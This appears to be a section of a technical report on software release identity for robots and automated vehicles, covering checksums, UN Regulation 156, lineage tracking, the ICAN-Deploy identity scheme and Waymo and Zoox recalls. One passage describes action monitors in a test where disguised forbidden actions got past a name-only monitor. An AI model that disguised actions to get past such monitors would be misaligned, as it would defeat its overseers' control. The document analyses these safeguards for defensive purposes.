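Industrial robots already identify one part of the release this way. A Universal Robots arm calculates a checksum from its safety configuration and displays it on the operator's screen. The integrator writes the checksum down after testing the installation, and a technician can later compare it with the one on the screen. If the checksum has four hexadecimal characters, two different configurations have about a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching. That is good enough to detect an accidental edit, but an attacker could search for dangerous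 settings that give the same checksum.

The checksum covers the safety settings and nothing else. In the table it stays at 8C1F despite the new firmware in joint 4.

Cars have a broader scheme under UN Regulation 156, which has been in force since January 2021 and sets rules for vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it. It introduced a software identification number called the RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, for example, so a car can have an R79SWIN that identifies the software relevant to its steering approval. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port.

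The manufacturer must change this number when an update to the relevant software requires an extended or new approval. The number is easy to read on the vehicle, and the manufacturer keeps a list elsewhere of the software versions it covers, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. The manufacturer must also identify which vehicles an update is for, confirm that the update suits their configuration, and assess whether it affects safety or any approved system.

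A software bill of materials lists the components of a program and their versions. If someone discovers a fault in a numerical library, an operator with such lists can quickly find every arm that uses it. The developer signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the list came from the developer and hasn't been altered. Tools such as in-toto also collect a signed statement for each step in building the program. A signature doesn't show that the program is safe or that a particular arm is running it. To check what an arm is running, the operator needs the arm to report hashes of its own software.

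Event logs can show when each software version was running. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to record events such as the system switching on or prompting the driver to take over, and the software present at each event must be identifiable. The EU's five-year log for machinery covers only interventions and versions of safety software. A warehouse could meet that rule without logging the picking policy's weights, and then couldn't tell which policy was running when a robot threw a box.

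### Tracing a policy back to its data

A hash identifies a policy but doesn't show where it came from. Suppose the team discovers that an arm with a faulty joint sensor recorded 40 of the policy's training demonstrations. The team would then have to find every policy trained on those demonstrations, including later policies fine-tuned from the first.

*RoboLineage* (June 2026) describes open-source software that keeps these links. AI agents review each trial and decide whether to add it to the training set, send it to a person for inspection or leave it out. The software freezes the accepted trials in a dataset lock before training starts. It then links the resulting checkpoint to that lock, the version of the training code and the parent policy. It adds the test results and the decision to deploy to the same record. Fixed rules check the hashes and file formats, while the agents make judgements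 such as whether a failed trial is still useful.

The researchers tested the review step on 500 trials of 25 tasks against decisions agreed by experts. The software matched the experts on 482 trials (96.4%). Of the 194 trials that the experts had rejected, it let four (2.1%) into the training set. When the same AI model received only the video, it matched the experts on 79.6% of trials and let in about 31 (16.0%) of the rejected ones. Human reviewers agreed with one another on 98.0% of trials before they conferred. The full system sent 74 trials to people for inspection, and operators later changed 18 decisions.

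Those figures depend on the AI model that does the reviewing. With a smaller model running on local hardware, agreement was 83.5% on a subset of 200 trials. A team that switches reviewing models will therefore train on different data even if it changes nothing else, so the record should also identify the reviewing model and its version.

The links take up little space. Each trial produced an average of 72.6 megabytes of raw recordings and 68 kilobytes of records about them, less than a thousandth as much. With the software, operators spent 13.7 minutes instead of 89.7 on a routine cycle of 30 trials, not counting data collection. Policies trained on data selected with the software succeeded about as often as those trained on the experts' selection (92.7% and 93.1%).

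None of these figures measures how quickly someone could trace a fault, which is the main reason for keeping such records in change control. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which the software recommended what data to collect next. When the software had access to the history of earlier rounds, the resulting policy stacked cubes in 83.3% of trials, compared with 70.0% without that history. *RoboLineage* did not test its dataset locks and release records separately from the rest of the system, or try the software on a large fleet.

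### Whether an update should change the identity

If a certificate identifies a robot by a hash of everything on it, the certificate no longer covers the robot after any update. A more stable identifier avoids this, but the certificate may then still apply after the robot's behaviour has changed from what the assessor tested.

Uptane, a security system for vehicle updates, tracks software files by their hashes. Two separate servers sign lists of approved files and their hashes. The car's computers check a new file against these lists before installing it, and the car reports what each computer has installed. A new version has a new hash, so it needs a new signed list.

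Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICAN-DEPLOY* that changing a robot's identity with every update would be too burdensome for robots that developers retrain often. In their example, a million driverless cars each get one update a week, so certifiers, insurers and regulators have to record a million identity changes a week, and rechecking a certificate typically takes hours or days. The example overstates the burden if most of the cars get the same files, because one new fleet code would cover all of those cars. But even one new approval a week would be hard to get for a company whose assessor takes months.

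Their alternative, ICAN-Deploy, dates from May 2026 and calculates the identity from the robot's role and permissions:

identity = SHA-256(basic instructions, environment rules, operating rules, capability names, assigned profile, version of the supervising software)

The hash includes capability names, such as "grasp" and "place", but not their version numbers. Replacing version 1.0 of "grasp" with version 1.1 therefore leaves the identity, and any certificate that refers to it, unchanged. Adding a capability called "toss" would change the identity.

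Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm over 100 update cycles, running each new version provisionally for 30 seconds before it replaced the old one. The identity was the same at all 400 recorded steps. A comparison version of the software, which included the version numbers in the hash, produced one identity before each update, another during the provisional period and a third afterwards.

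This result follows from the design, since a hash can't change when none of its inputs do. The paper responds to the objection that its central property is a tautology by noting that the comparison version loses the property after one setting changes. That comparison confirms that the program works as intended, but it isn't evidence that the 100 new versions were safe.

In a second test, the researchers made the monitoring software crash during 50 provisional updates. ICAN-Deploy restored the old version every time. Without its recovery code, the new version stayed active all 50 times, even though the update had failed. A team that relied on the update's status would have recorded the wrong version.

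The main objection to ICAN-Deploy is that a robot's behaviour can change while its hash stays the same. Qin and colleagues accept that "identity invariance is not behavioural invariance", and give the example of a later "grasp" that uses more torque. They rely on other checks to control such changes. Yet they also say that once a system is certified, developers can ship any new version of its named capabilities under the same certificate. This is unsafe if the certificate is based on trials, because the test results no longer apply once a developer retrains the policy, though it would be reasonable for a certificate about what the robot is permitted to do. If the warehouse policy learned to toss boxes as part of "place", its ICAN-Deploy identity would stay the same.

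*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a more detailed version. Its hash covers the robot's purpose, prohibitions, authority, capabilities and memory structure, the bodies it may use, who may update it and how auditors check it. The robot may learn freely within those limits without changing its identity. Any change that widens the limits, including a new body or a new model supplier, needs the operator's signature and produces a new hash. The paper shares several authors with the first, so it is not independent support for it.

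A monitor enforces the limits by examining the effect of each action before allowing it. In a software test environment, a monitor that checked only the names of actions allowed 75% of 32 disguised forbidden actions, while one that traced what each action did allowed none. Tracing works there because a program can observe which file a command is about to change. It is much harder to establish in advance whether a gripper movement will crush someone's hand. The paper acknowledges that reliable monitors exist only for restricted kinds of action.

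The proposal leaves the weights out of the hash because any record of them would be outdated within days on a robot that learns in service. That is a fair concern for such robots, although a team could save and hash the weights every night. The concern doesn't apply to the warehouse arm, whose weights stay fixed between releases.

Another experiment in the paper gives a good reason to keep the weights on record. Two leading AI models from different companies gave the same answers to all 24 questions in a test of their judgement, so that test would not detect a supplier replacing one with the other. A signed hash of the weights from the supplier would, as long as the supplier was honest.

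A robot should have a stable code that identifies what it is allowed to do and a second code, changed with every update, that identifies what it is running. Test results should always refer to the second code. UN Regulation 156 already combines a fairly stable number with a full list of versions.

### What the records did in the 2026 recalls

Waymo and Zoox run driverless taxis in American cities. Both own their fleets, so they can look up the software on any car. Three of their recalls show how companies use such records. They concern flooded roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) and heavy smoke (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026).

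| Recall | Units | Restriction | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | New weather limits and map changes on 20 April | In development when Waymo reported |
| Waymo, freeway construction | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving from 19 May | On all driverless-capable cars by 29 June |
| Zoox, heavy smoke | 105 | Stronger measures to avoid active fires | Released to all cars in use on 15 July |

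The first use of a release record is to find the affected units. Waymo identified its affected cars using information about each car's software and whether the car could drive without a human driver. Zoox listed the software installed on its public-road taxis since 23 April 2026. In an earlier recall (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, 2025), Zoox named release number 24.32 and other affected releases. A release number or a hash is safer than a date if some vehicles install updates late.

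Companies also need release records when they restrict how robots are used. On the day one of its empty cars drove into a flooded road, Waymo used weather controls and maps to limit where and in what weather its fleet could operate. A record of only the model's weights would not distinguish a restricted car from an unrestricted one. The warehouse record includes task limits for the same reason.

The third use of a release record is to confirm which robots have received a remedy. Waymo began installing its construction-zone update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, four days before every driverless-capable car had the update. During those four days, it needed to know which cars had it.

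These recalls are evidence of gaps in capability rather than regressions. None of the three reports states that an earlier version handled the situation better. Both Waymo recalls go back to March 2022, which suggests that the cars had never fully had the ability. Zoox's recall begins with software from a particular day, but the report doesn't compare that software with earlier versions. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* quotes the head of NHTSA calling the inability to handle emergency scenes "a functional insufficiency".

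A December 2025 Waymo recall involved a regression. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses. In the release of 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and the software began wrongly classifying the cars as blocking the bus. The fault appeared only with that release. Comparing version records would have pointed to the prediction software, but someone would still have had to work out that the older feature depended on it.

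Waymo noticed that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected units between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A year later, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that NHTSA was investigating whether the update had worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

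A release record can confirm that a car has the new version, but engineers have to check the car's later behaviour to find out whether the fault has gone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes Zoox cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions. Zoox counted 62 cases. Its November 2025 update dealt with some of the causes, and it needed another update in December to deal with more of them. Waymo also continued to have problems on freeways after its construction-zone update. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars and took them off freeways again.

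The warehouse team can check whether a fix worked by logging each thrown box under the release identity of the arm that threw it. Suppose the five arms threw six boxes in 120,000 picks with the faulty version and one box in the same number of picks with the corrected version. If the fix had no effect, a result at least this favourable would occur about 6% of the time. The fix has probably helped, but the barrier should stay up while the team collects data from more picks.
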